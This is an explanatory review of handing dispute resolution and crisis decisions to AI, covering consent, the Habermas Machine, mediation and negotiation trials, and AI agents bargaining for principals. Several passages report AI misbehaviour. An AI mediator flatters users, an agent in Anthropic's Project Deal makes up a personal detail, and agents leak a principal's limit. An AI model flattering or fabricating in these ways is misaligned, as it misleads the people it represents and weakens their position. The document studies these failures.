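# Delegating conflict resolution and crisis decisions to AI: legitimacy, accountability, risks and governance

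## What it means to delegate a conflict to AI

Delegating a conflict to AI means giving an AI system some or all of the work of settling a dispute or deciding what to do in an emergency. The task can be as small as softening an angry message between two business partners or as large as writing the ruling that both must obey.

Automated dispute resolution is older than current AI. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, trace it to the mid-1990s, when strangers began trading over the internet and found courts and human mediators impractical for small losses at a long distance. eBay built a tiered complaints process that relied on automation, and courts later moved small claims, traffic cases, family matters and evictions online. Automation suited disputes that were numerous, simple and easy to sort. Newer systems also handle disputes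 that depend on wording and feeling.

Almost all of these newer systems run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to predict which word or word fragment is likely to come next. They write by repeating that prediction. This basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, so a model sometimes produces a hallucination, which is false content presented as fact, such as a court case that never took place.

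### What makes an outcome binding

Negotiation is back-and-forth communication between parties who have, in the words of Sacramento State's *A Glossary of Negotiation Terms*, "some interests that are shared and others that are opposed". The parties deal with each other directly, and usually neither has to start. According to the United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992), talks between states begin only if the invited state accepts, although some treaties oblige their members to negotiate when a dispute arises. The result binds the parties once they put it into a legally recognised form, usually a contract or a treaty.

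In mediation, a neutral third party helps the others reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), written for wars and political conflicts, makes mediation conditional on the parties' consent. They may at first consent only to mediation of particular issues, and may later withdraw their consent. The mediator must treat all sides fairly and have no material interest in the outcome, but may openly uphold certain universal principles.

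A mediated outcome becomes binding when the parties sign it, though between states a signature may not be enough. According to a University of London study guide on international courts, diplomatic methods do not usually produce a legally binding result unless the states write it into a binding instrument. Companies have a stronger tool in the Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty in force since 2020, under which courts in member countries enforce signed settlements of international commercial disputes. *The Singapore Convention on Mediation*, a lecture by Morris-Sharma (2025), who chaired the treaty negotiations, lists the grounds on which a court may refuse enforcement. They include a mediator's serious breach of the applicable standards and a mediator's failure to disclose facts that cast doubt on their impartiality, if that failure materially influenced a party. The treaty does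 not cover consumer, family, inheritance or employment disputes, according to *Singapore Convention on Mediation*, a brochure from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL).

In arbitration, the parties agree in advance to obey the decision of a private judge. This binding decision is called an award, and the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), known as the New York Convention, gives it force across borders. A court in a member country must respect a written agreement to arbitrate and send the dispute to the arbitrator if one party asks. The loser can resist enforcement only on a few grounds, such as that the agreement was invalid, that the loser had no chance to present a case, or that the award went beyond the questions the parties had submitted. A court may also refuse of its own accord if enforcement would violate public policy.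 UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, explains that the court may not examine the award on its merits, so an ordinary mistake is not a ground for refusing enforcement.

The parties to an arbitration consent once, at the start, and many do so without noticing. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School says that anyone who has owned a cell phone or received a credit card has probably signed an arbitration agreement.

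Kuipers (2022), in *Crisis management in government*, defines a crisis as a serious threat to the core values or critical functioning of a community or organisation, combined with pressure to act fast and deep uncertainty about causes and consequences. An order to evacuate a city binds residents without their consent because the law gives an official the power to issue it. Officials also use exceptional powers in crises, such as lethal force or limits on civil liberties. Others mostly review these decisions afterwards, judging whether the officials followed due process as far as circumstances allowed, upheld core values and acted proportionately.

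### Five roles, by the power handed over

If a homeowner refuses to pay the last $20,000 of a builder's bill, an AI system could play at least five roles in the dispute, each giving it more formal power than the one before.

The AI could advise one side. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a paper on AI help in bargaining, separates two versions of this role. An adviser recommends an offer or a reply and gives its reasons, while a coach comments on a plan that the user has already made. The homeowner can ignore either at any time, and the builder may never learn that it exists. An AI system that recommends a course of action to a minister or a military commander has the same formal position. The official may reject the recommendation, though a crisis leaves little time to decide whether to do so.

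An AI mediator proposes terms or statements to all sides. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy recount that scholars of online dispute resolution call technology a "fourth party", which either supports or replaces the human third party. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements for people who disagree, is an example of an AI mediator. Until they sign, the homeowner and the builder can each reject every draft or walk out. The mediator's power comes from its control of the process, since it orders the issues, rephrases grievances and selects which compromises the parties see. Human mediators have this power too. According to the United Nations guidance, they usually have wide latitude over procedure, while their scope for proposing substantive terms varies.

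An AI delegate goes further, because it negotiates or deliberates for one party, its principal, and can commit that party. In *Choose Your Agent*, the delegate chooses a move and carries it out; the user can read the rationale but cannot veto or change the move. The homeowner's real chance to refuse is therefore when setting the delegate's limits. The homeowner can dismiss the delegate afterwards, but this does not undo what it has already agreed to. The builder can still turn down any offer.

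Much depends on how the principal sets the limits. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper about software agents that use people's online accounts, requires the agent's authority to be revocable and limited in scope. If the user cannot revoke it, delegation starts to resemble a transfer of the account. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", in which the principal approves rules in advance instead of approving each act. An action falls inside the envelope only if it passes four tests (semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional). The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must refer the matter upwards or abstain outside it. Where the tests can give only a probability, more severe actions require greater confidence. The homeowner might let the delegate settle for anything up to $12,000, make it ask before going to $14,000, and forbid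 any promise about future work.

*Habermolt* (2026), a paper on group deliberation, adds that people must be able to inspect and correct what an agent said in their name. This safeguard works better for opinions than for deals, because a participant can correct a misreported view later, but a builder who has accepted an offer from a homeowner's agent has good reason to hold the homeowner to it.

In the fourth role, the system drafts a decision and a human signs it. For example, the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review. The arbitrator can refuse the draft at any point before signing, but the parties gave up that choice when they agreed to arbitrate. This role has a human in the loop in the usual sense that someone must approve the output before it takes effect.

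The value of a human's signature depends on what the human does before signing. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economists Aghion and Tirole, who distinguished formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager still signs off. An arbitrator who reads a fluent draft award but none of the evidence keeps only formal authority.

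The last role is sole decider, where the AI's decision takes effect with no human review. The parties can refuse before any dispute exists, by declining the contract clause, or after the decision, on whatever narrow grounds the law allows. Someone may still control the system. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent delegated as long as a principal can revoke or override its authority, and autonomous when nobody can, regardless of where its goals came from or whether somebody owns it. By that test, an AI judge that an arbitration body could suspend is still a delegated system. But only the body can suspend it, so that power is little help to a homeowner who has just lost.

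The ranking is based on formal power, which can differ from actual influence. An AI that advises a president who has ten minutes to decide may matter far more than one that decides $50 refunds on its own.

### Agreement, imposed decision and predicted agreement

Suppose an AI system reads the building contract and the messages and arrives at $13,000. That number can mean three different things.

If the system proposes $13,000 and both sides sign, they have an agreement. Its authority comes from their acceptance, and the quality of the reasoning behind the figure hardly matters. If the system orders the homeowner to pay $13,000, it has imposed a decision, which rests on the parties' earlier consent to the procedure or on a law that gives the decider power. If the system calculates that the two would have settled at $13,000 had they bargained, it has made a prediction, and neither party has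 yet accepted anything.

The interest in predicted agreement comes partly from contractualism, a family of ethical views that judge a rule by whether the people it affects could agree to it, or could reasonably reject it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) distinguishes actual bargaining from mechanisms that simulate the agreement people would reach, for example by building a model of each bargainer and letting the models negotiate. The paper asks when actual bargaining is worth the time and effort, and regards it as particularly important in new situations with many parties who need a definitive agreement. The most abstract simulations rely on strong assumptions, such as everyone following the same policy. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) takes a more formal approach, modeling moral evaluation as a hypothetical negotiation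 in which each affected agent can raise reasons for or against an act.

An AI mediator needs such predictions because it has to guess what both sides might accept before it can draft a useful proposal. A bad guess does little harm, since the parties can say no. Prediction becomes a problem when a decider uses it to defend an award on the ground that the parties would have agreed anyway. The prediction may be accurate, but a homeowner who would probably have said yes has still lost the chance to say no or to ask for something in return, such as a repaired gutter. Morris-Sharma points to a practical difference as well, arguing that parties are more likely to carry out terms they reached themselves than terms an outsider imposed.

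### The case for delegation and the case against it

Supporters of delegation can argue that mediators are in short supply. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) reports that demand for mediation is growing and that many countries require it before a lawsuit, while mediators spend much of their effort on scheduling, chasing the parties and paperwork. Software could do some of this work at any hour and for less money, which would matter most in disputes too small to justify a professional's fee. AI could also bring more groups into peace processes and make mediation more efficient, according to *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025). AI delegates might spare participants the hours that deliberation takes even when an AI mediates. These gains still need to be tested. Garcia Ayala and colleagues expect AI agents to create new work of oversight and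 explanation for mediators, which could offset the savings. It is also unclear whether the additional participants would gain any influence over the result, and whether quick, cheap settlements last as long as slow ones.

The first objection to delegation concerns consent. It is unclear whether someone who clicked through a phone contract has agreed to an AI judge in a way that should bind them later. It is also unclear who must explain a wrong decision, correct it and pay for the damage. A party who learns how the system responds might phrase its claims to exploit that, and an operator might bias the proposals without either side noticing, though we need evidence on how easily and how often these things happen. Control could also become concentrated if a few models handled millions of disputes. Mathen and Sharma warn that powerful actors may use AI tools to advance their own interests in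 peace processes where others have less technology. Even an honest operator has to choose whose values the system puts first, and Garcia Ayala and colleagues argue that any choice among the mediators, the parties, the host institution and the paying client will serve at least one of them badly. The strength of each objection depends on the AI's role. Doubts about consent might rule out an AI that decides alone, but they hardly apply to an adviser that the homeowner can switch off.

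## How AI mediators draft proposals, and what trials have found

An AI mediator has to find wording that opposing sides will accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does this for political questions, such as whether the United Kingdom should lower its voting age to 16. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree, an idea that some political theorists dispute. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the system and tested it in 2023 with 5,734 adults in the UK, most of whom came from an online crowdsourcing platform (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

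### From private opinions to a group statement

The participants work in groups of about five, and a round on one question takes about 15 minutes. They never speak to each other, much as in a caucus, where a human mediator talks to each side in a separate room.

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. A large language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
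3. A smaller model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the candidates, going by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system runs this simulated election several times to give people several statements to compare. They rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the group's choice.
5. Each person writes a private critique of the chosen statement. The system drafts new candidates in the light of the critiques and repeats the selection.
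6. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best revised statement and the best original one.

The system therefore relies on predicted agreement only to decide which drafts people see. Someone whose preferences the reward model predicted incorrectly can still rank a draft last and say why, but cannot vote for a draft that the simulated election has already eliminated.

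DeepMind's team trained both models on earlier rounds of the same exercise, in which 2,473 people in 578 groups discussed 1,630 questions. The writing model learned from statements that participants had rated highly. The reward model learned from their rankings, which the team split into pairs, so that someone who ranked statement X above statement Y supplied one example of a choice. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, connects such choices to scores. If a person's scores for the two statements are x and y, then

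P(X above Y) = exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(y))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the choices people made. Sorting the scores then gives each person's predicted ranking.

### Choosing a winner when majorities run in a circle

An earlier version of the system combined people's scores instead of their rankings. Its designers tried rules that ranged from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissenting person, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). All such rules assume that the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's, and they may reward people who exaggerate. A ranking records only the order of preferences, so people gain less by exaggerating, although they can still misreport what they want.

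Rankings can also produce majorities that contradict each other, so that whichever draft the group adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. Suppose nine people rank three drafts from best to worst. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. When the drafts are compared two at a time, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

The Schulze method resolves the cycle by counting indirect victories as well as direct ones. A path from one draft to another is a chain in which each draft beats the next. The strength of a path is the smallest number of voters behind any victory in it. For each pair of drafts, the method finds the strongest path in each direction and compares the two.

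| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path the other way | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B, strength 6 | B→C→A, strength 5 (links of 7 and 5) | A |
| A and C | A→B→C, strength 6 (links of 6 and 7) | C→A, strength 5 | A |
| B and C | B→C, strength 7 | C→A→B, strength 5 (links of 5 and 6) | B |

A wins both of its comparisons, so A is the group's statement, even though the five people who prefer C to A are a majority. The method overrides that majority because it is the narrowest in the circle, and whichever statement won, some majority would have preferred another.

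The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates, which a language model writing 16 drafts is likely to produce. In a simple count of first choices, A would win with four votes to B's three and C's two. Now suppose the model writes two almost identical versions of A, and A's four supporters split evenly between them. B wins the simple count with three votes, although nobody has changed their mind. Under the Schulze method, B still loses to each version of A by 6 to 3, and one of the two versions wins.

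### The results from 2023

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues divided 439 participants into 75 groups of about six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators were trained to write group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly (odds ratio 1.36, where 1 means no difference) and rated their quality higher (odds ratio 1.54). The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tend to rate longer statements higher, but the advantage in endorsement remained after a correction for length.

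That advantage is real but modest, and the human mediators were laypeople. A professional mediator would normally ask questions before drafting, and the human mediators here could not revise their drafts because this comparison left out the critique stage. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. It found no significant difference in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The gap in speed was larger, with the machine needing seconds and the humans several minutes.

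Across three further cohorts, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, people chose the statement revised using their critiques over the original 64 to 68% of the time. To test whether they did so merely because they had put in more work by then, Tessler and colleagues asked another 245 people to write critiques and then showed them statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher.

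The researchers also used those three cohorts for an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see which ones matter. Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 essay that the simulated election (the reward model and the voting rule) contributed most to the statements' popularity. So the quality of the system depends heavily on how well it predicts people's reactions. If the reward model predicts some people less accurately than others, for instance because they write in non-standard English, the simulated election misrepresents their preferences before they have voted. In the 2024 paper, the purpose-trained system also appeared to do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model working from instructions alone.

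Tessler and colleagues' boldest claim is that deliberation reduced division within groups. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. A five-person group split 3 to 2 scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. After deliberation, the score rose by about eight points on average. One member joining the majority in a group split 3 to 2 adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

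Reading other people's views does not seem to explain the change. Another 372 participants rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement did not change. The change also does not seem to depend on AI. Views converged to a similar extent in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the procedure of private opinions and a shared draft accounts for much of the change. Participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group in 30%. They answered the surveys immediately after deliberating, so the surveys did not measure whether the shift lasted.

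To find out whose views ended up in the statements, the researchers converted each text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning and measured where it fell on a line between "agree" and "disagree". In groups that started out divided, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 after the critiques. The measure is rough, since a person's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in the answers people gave when asked directly. Among the participants themselves, however, the majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29 to 32% of rounds compared with 20 to 26%.

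Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. Participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. Opinion across the whole sample also moved in one direction on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not shift. Unlike in a normal citizens' assembly, participants heard no experts and did no fact-finding, and the system cannot check facts itself. If all five members of a group believe something false, the group statement may well repeat it.

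None of these groups had to bear the consequences of what they endorsed. People can sincerely endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement without resolving it. That may be enough for a public consultation, but a homeowner and a builder disputing a bill would still have to agree on how much is owed.

### Attempts since then

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and today's models write far better. Evidence from human participants has grown more slowly than the models have improved. In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that there had been "relatively little empirical work" on how well language models support deliberation. They propose involving more people by dividing a thousand residents into a hundred virtual tables of ten. The system would produce a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for everyone, and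 people could inspect the statements at every level. Nobody has yet shown that the final statement would still have any substance.

Other researchers have changed the format. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles in which language models facilitated consensus-building discussions in real time. ChatGPT 4.0 did best at bringing participants into line with its own proposals. In *Habermolt*, agents deliberate in people's place. Researchers have also turned to disputes, where the parties want incompatible things and at least one of them is usually angry.

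### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Most early work on AI in disputes used recorded arguments instead of live mediation. Researchers asked a language model what it would have said at each point and had outside raters compare its messages with those of novice human mediators. The raters preferred the model's messages. A live trial followed in September 2026. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared disputes with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator.

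In the fictional dispute, a buyer orders a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the seller has sent the wrong one and demands a refund. The seller replies that the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other before the conversation starts. They have to settle the refund (full, partial or none), what happens to each review, and who apologises. The sellers were 164 crowd workers in the United States, who were paid $3.50 and could earn up to $3 more if they got what they wanted. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every buyer. The sellers learned this in a debriefing afterwards.

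The AI mediator used two newer OpenAI models. GPT-5 mini read each message and rated from one to ten whether to step in, and if the rating was above seven, the full GPT-5 wrote a message. The 50 human mediators were also crowd workers and had the same instructions, which were to let the parties resolve things themselves if possible and to step in if, for example, the exchange turned hostile or got stuck. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue, whereas a real mediator has to draw this out of people who may prefer to hide it.

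| | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 58.0% |

The AI-mediated disputes ended in a deal most often, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = .53). Because the groups were small, the 11-point gap between AI and human mediators has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The trial therefore can't establish whether AI mediation makes a settlement more likely, less likely or neither. It also provides no evidence that the human mediators helped, so an AI could outperform them without being a good mediator.

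Hale and Gratch did find an effect on emotion. Another model, GPT-4.1, labelled the feelings in every message. The sellers' score for negative emotion, on a scale from zero to one, fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly around the human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where GPT-5 mini would have stepped in. The score adds up anger, sadness and fear. When people labelled a sample of the same messages, their ratings of anger agreed moderately with the model's (a correlation of .58), but their ratings of sadness and fear hardly agreed with it (.10 and .03). The result is therefore most reliable for anger, but for anger alone the difference between the conditions just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .07).

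The trial also tested whether mediation helps people find trades that leave both better off. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues. The AI buyer always put 57 on the refund, 16 on getting the seller's review removed, 14 on keeping its own review up and 13 on an apology. For example, a seller might put 70 points on getting the buyer's review removed and 10 on each of the other issues. If this seller gives a full refund and the buyer takes its review down, the buyer gains 57 points and the seller 70. If the seller refuses the refund and the buyer's review stays up, the buyer gains only 14 and the seller 10.

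Hale and Gratch measure the room for such trades as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of priorities:

potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

Here b and s are the buyer's and the seller's lists of points. The measure is zero if the two lists have the same proportions, and it grows as the priorities diverge. The seller in the example scores about 0.59. A seller with the sample's average priorities would score only about 0.08, because both sides cared most about the refund.

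As the potential rose, disputes with an AI mediator pulled ahead of those with a human one in total points, though this too fell just short of significance (p = .056). The effect might be real, plausibly because the AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The AI's proposals were specific, such as a full refund if the buyer returns the jersey and pays the shipping, while a typical human message told both sides they would have to compromise. However, Hale and Gratch did not test whether the suggestions caused the better deals.

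These findings all come from chats between a person and an AI model. A model playing an angry buyer has no pride or personal stake to protect, and it may respond to another model's suggestions more readily than a person would. Sellers who walked away lost at most a $3 bonus. In a real dispute, walking away can lead to a lawsuit, which should make people more willing to settle but also more suspicious of whoever proposes the terms. Hale and Gratch say that professional use would require tests against trained mediators.

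### Preparing one side at a time

Professional mediators often speak to each party alone before the joint session to learn what they want and prepare them to negotiate, but they also often skip this step. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive contact with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. Software could hold these separate conversations with all parties at the same time, and a human would still run the joint session.

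Bergen and Kraus's system, reported in June 2026, divides the work among four modules, all running on GPT-4o. One module estimates a party's priorities and mood, and another talks with that party. A third, the critic, approves or rejects each reply before the party sees it. After the conversation, the fourth writes a report for the human mediator. The system has no information about what the other parties want.

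In the first of two studies, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty of them talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups. On a five-point scale, trust rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. The AI was better at working out what the students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professionals. Only the human mediators significantly raised the students' confidence in negotiating. Neither made the students feel better prepared to understand the other side, a main purpose of the exercise.

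The AI also flattered people. Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human mediators' rate of 18.9%, and users often complained that it was too positive. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 points on average), whereas those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). An assistant that keeps telling people their demands are reasonable may make them more stubborn when they meet the other side.

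Bergen and Kraus then told the conversation module to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently. They also made the critic stricter, and it rejected 22.2% of messages instead of 2.6%. With 22 new students, affirmation dropped to 16.8%. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly this time, but the gain in trust was smaller and could be chance (p = .21). People may prefer a flattering mediator, in which case a company that tunes its product for user satisfaction would push it in the wrong direction, toward flattery. The two versions were not tested against each other, so the change in instructions may not explain every difference between the studies.

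No negotiation followed either study. The quarrel with roommates was fictional, and all the outcomes apart from the conversation analysis are students' reports of how they felt a few minutes later. It is unknown whether the preparation would have led to better agreements.

### Negotiations in which every party is simulated

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and they get harder to organise as the number of parties grows, so some researchers use language models in place of people. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses six teaching cases from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. In one, a drug company and a health insurer are deadlocked over a contract. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, played the parties, each with fixed preferences. In some runs the researchers told all the parties to compete, to accommodate each other or to avoid the difficult topics,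 and in others they gave no such instruction.

Two kinds of AI mediator took part, both running on GPT-4.1. The generic one had simple instructions about when and how to speak. The "socially intelligent" one first checked the conversation for misunderstandings, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and communication breakdowns. If a problem seemed urgent enough, it drafted three responses and used the one it scored highest. The main measure was the percentage-point rise in agreement from the first ten turns to the last ten.

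| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No instruction | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

The table as a whole is much less encouraging than its last row, which Liu and colleagues emphasise. In that row, the more elaborate mediator beat the generic one by 3.6 points. When the parties were not told how to behave, mediation made practically no difference. When they preferred to leave difficult topics until later, both mediators made things worse, perhaps by raising those topics too early. Each figure averages only 30 conversations, so differences of a point or two could easily be noise.

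The measure of agreement has weaknesses. GPT-4.1 was both the mediator and the judge of how far the parties agreed, although human annotators confirmed 91% of its judgments about which of two passages showed more agreement. More surprisingly, its scores for how intelligent an intervention was had no relation to whether agreement then rose (a correlation of 0.01). Liu and colleagues suggest that entrenched parties reject even good advice, and that a good mediator sometimes has to bring a hidden disagreement into the open before anyone can resolve it. Both are true of human disputes. But if agreement can fall as easily after a good intervention as after a bad one, a few turns are too few for the benchmark to distinguish a mediator's skill from its mistakes.

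Simulations can start from real cases. For *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 972 disputes from 15 published books on mediation, most of them about neighbours, work, family or land. Language models turned the accounts into structured dialogues, with the facts and applicable laws held fixed. The benchmark tracks how each party's attitude changes, because two disputes can reach the same settlement in the same number of turns but leave the parties in very different states of mind. However, language models still play the parties in the tests, and successes may be overrepresented in published cases.

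Mediators disagree about what good mediation is. The 11 strategies in *ProMediConv* come largely from Chinese practitioner manuals. In the example of one strategy, strategic ambiguity, the mediator tells a young couple not to dwell on who is right or wrong. Other mediators would object to pushing the parties this way. A divorce mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed considered even pressing for an agreement to be "overstepping". An AI system trained on one tradition will apply that tradition's methods in disputes between people who expect another.

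### What working mediators want from AI

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of almost 14 years' experience. They were fairly open to AI. Sixteen were interested in a system that would support a live session without taking it over. Ten wanted help with notes or with questions to get the parties talking, and eight wanted help drafting agreements. One said a complicated agreement can take seven hours to write, for example when a divorcing couple will keep owning a house together and decide years later whether to sell it.

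The mediators disagreed most about proposals. One liked the idea of an AI that would tell people their odds in court, since parties often overestimate their case and a neutral mediator cannot easily say so. Another, whom the paper calls Lina, had seen an AI system suggest a settlement figure that became an anchor. The parties kept returning to it, and it stalled the talks. In the jersey trial, by contrast, frequent, specific proposals seemed to be the AI mediator's main strength. A concrete offer may help in a short chat over four issues, but in a long negotiation it may arrive before the parties have said what they really want. A number from a computer can also seem more objective than it is.

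The mediators also judged success differently from the researchers who run trials. Several cared more about whether the parties could talk to each other afterwards than about whether they signed anything. One workplace mediator described people who agree to disagree, let the matter go and return to work with nothing in writing, an outcome that would have counted as an impasse and scored zero points in the jersey trial.

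Garcia Ayala and colleagues then sketched three AI tools based on the interviews and looked for ways each could fail, but did not build or test any of them. One tool would display the range of terms that both sides might accept, but a lawyer could distort it by making an extreme demand. Another would warn mediators if they strayed from an agreed plan, but it might interrupt just as their improvisation was starting to win someone's trust.

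The third would screen cases for domestic violence, which existing screening tools can miss in as many as 70% of cases. Even an accurate warning could do harm if it stopped the mediation automatically. A divorce mediator in the study described clients who knowingly give up money they could win in court because mediation gets them away from an abusive spouse sooner. The tool might also misjudge the parties, since an abuser can seem calm and reasonable while the victim is incoherent. Experienced mediators miss signs of abuse too. One thought a half-hour session had gone well until the husband wrote privately that his wife was verbally abusive and that they could not go on together.

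## AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf

An AI agent that negotiates for someone has to learn what that person wants, stay within their limits, exchange offers with the other side and then commit them to a deal. The person is usually not present to correct a misunderstanding on the spot, as a party in mediation can, and may learn of a mistake at any of these steps only after the deal is done.

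### Preferences that nobody states

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent follows this instruction and buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. This is an expensive mistake, because the traveller would have ruled out such a ticket but never thought to mention it.

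To test how well people convey their preferences, Ellis and Huang asked 267 US adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then write instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's past choices, and another received the written instructions. The copy with the past choices correctly predicted 74% of the person's decisions in 13 new lottery pairs, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71%. Just two past choices were as useful as the instructions. When an AI model wrote the instructions instead, the agent did about as well as it had with the past choices, which shows that written instructions can convey these preferences but people have trouble writing them.

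The three-point gap is small, and for about a quarter of people the instructions worked better. The error rate is more worrying, because both agents got more than a quarter of the choices wrong even though each choice had only two options and involved only money. Some of these errors probably reflect people's own inconsistency. When people had to pick the agent that served them better, they did not do significantly better than chance.

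Much more can go unsaid in a negotiation. The homeowner in dispute with the builder might care less about the final bill than about never having that builder in the house again, and might realise this only when the builder offers to repair the gutter for free.

A short interview can easily miss things an agent needs to know about the person it represents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded employees' belongings for a week in December 2025, after interviewing each employee for less than ten minutes. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but did not know that he had no need for a second. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a detail it did not know and apologised for being busy moving into a new home.

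### Keeping to the limits and keeping them secret

Language models usually try to help whoever they are talking to. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that this is the wrong aim for an agent that talks to the person it represents (its principal) in one conversation and to the other side in another. For example, an agent negotiating with a builder lets its principal down if it reveals the principal's deadline when the builder asks. But an agent that is suspicious of every question will also refuse reasonable requests from its own principal. The 13 leading models that Li and Shi tested differed sharply in how they handled this problem. Li works at Pine AI, an AI agent company.

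In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents against the duties that American agency law imposes on human representatives, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within their authority. Each agent received two limits like those of the homeowner's delegate, which may settle for up to $12,000 on its own but must ask before going higher. The most the homeowner would pay is $14,000.

Liu measures how good a deal is for the principal as a share of what an agent could have won without breaking any duty:

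surplus = (v − r) / (v* − r)

Here v is the value of the deal, r is the value of the worst deal the principal would accept, and v* is the value of the best deal a faithful agent could have reached. If the builder would have accepted as little as $10,000, a settlement at $11,200 saves the homeowner $2,800 out of a possible $4,000, a surplus of 0.70.

A simple rule-based agent reached exactly that average. Liu then added one sentence to its messages, revealing the principal's limit, and changed nothing else. Every agreement was then at the limit, and the surplus fell to zero. In the example, that sentence would cost the homeowner $2,800. The other side was a program that always offered the revealed limit and refused to move, whereas language models often fail to exploit such a disclosure. The result therefore shows how much a disclosure loses against an opponent that fully exploits it, as a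 large company's agent might well do.

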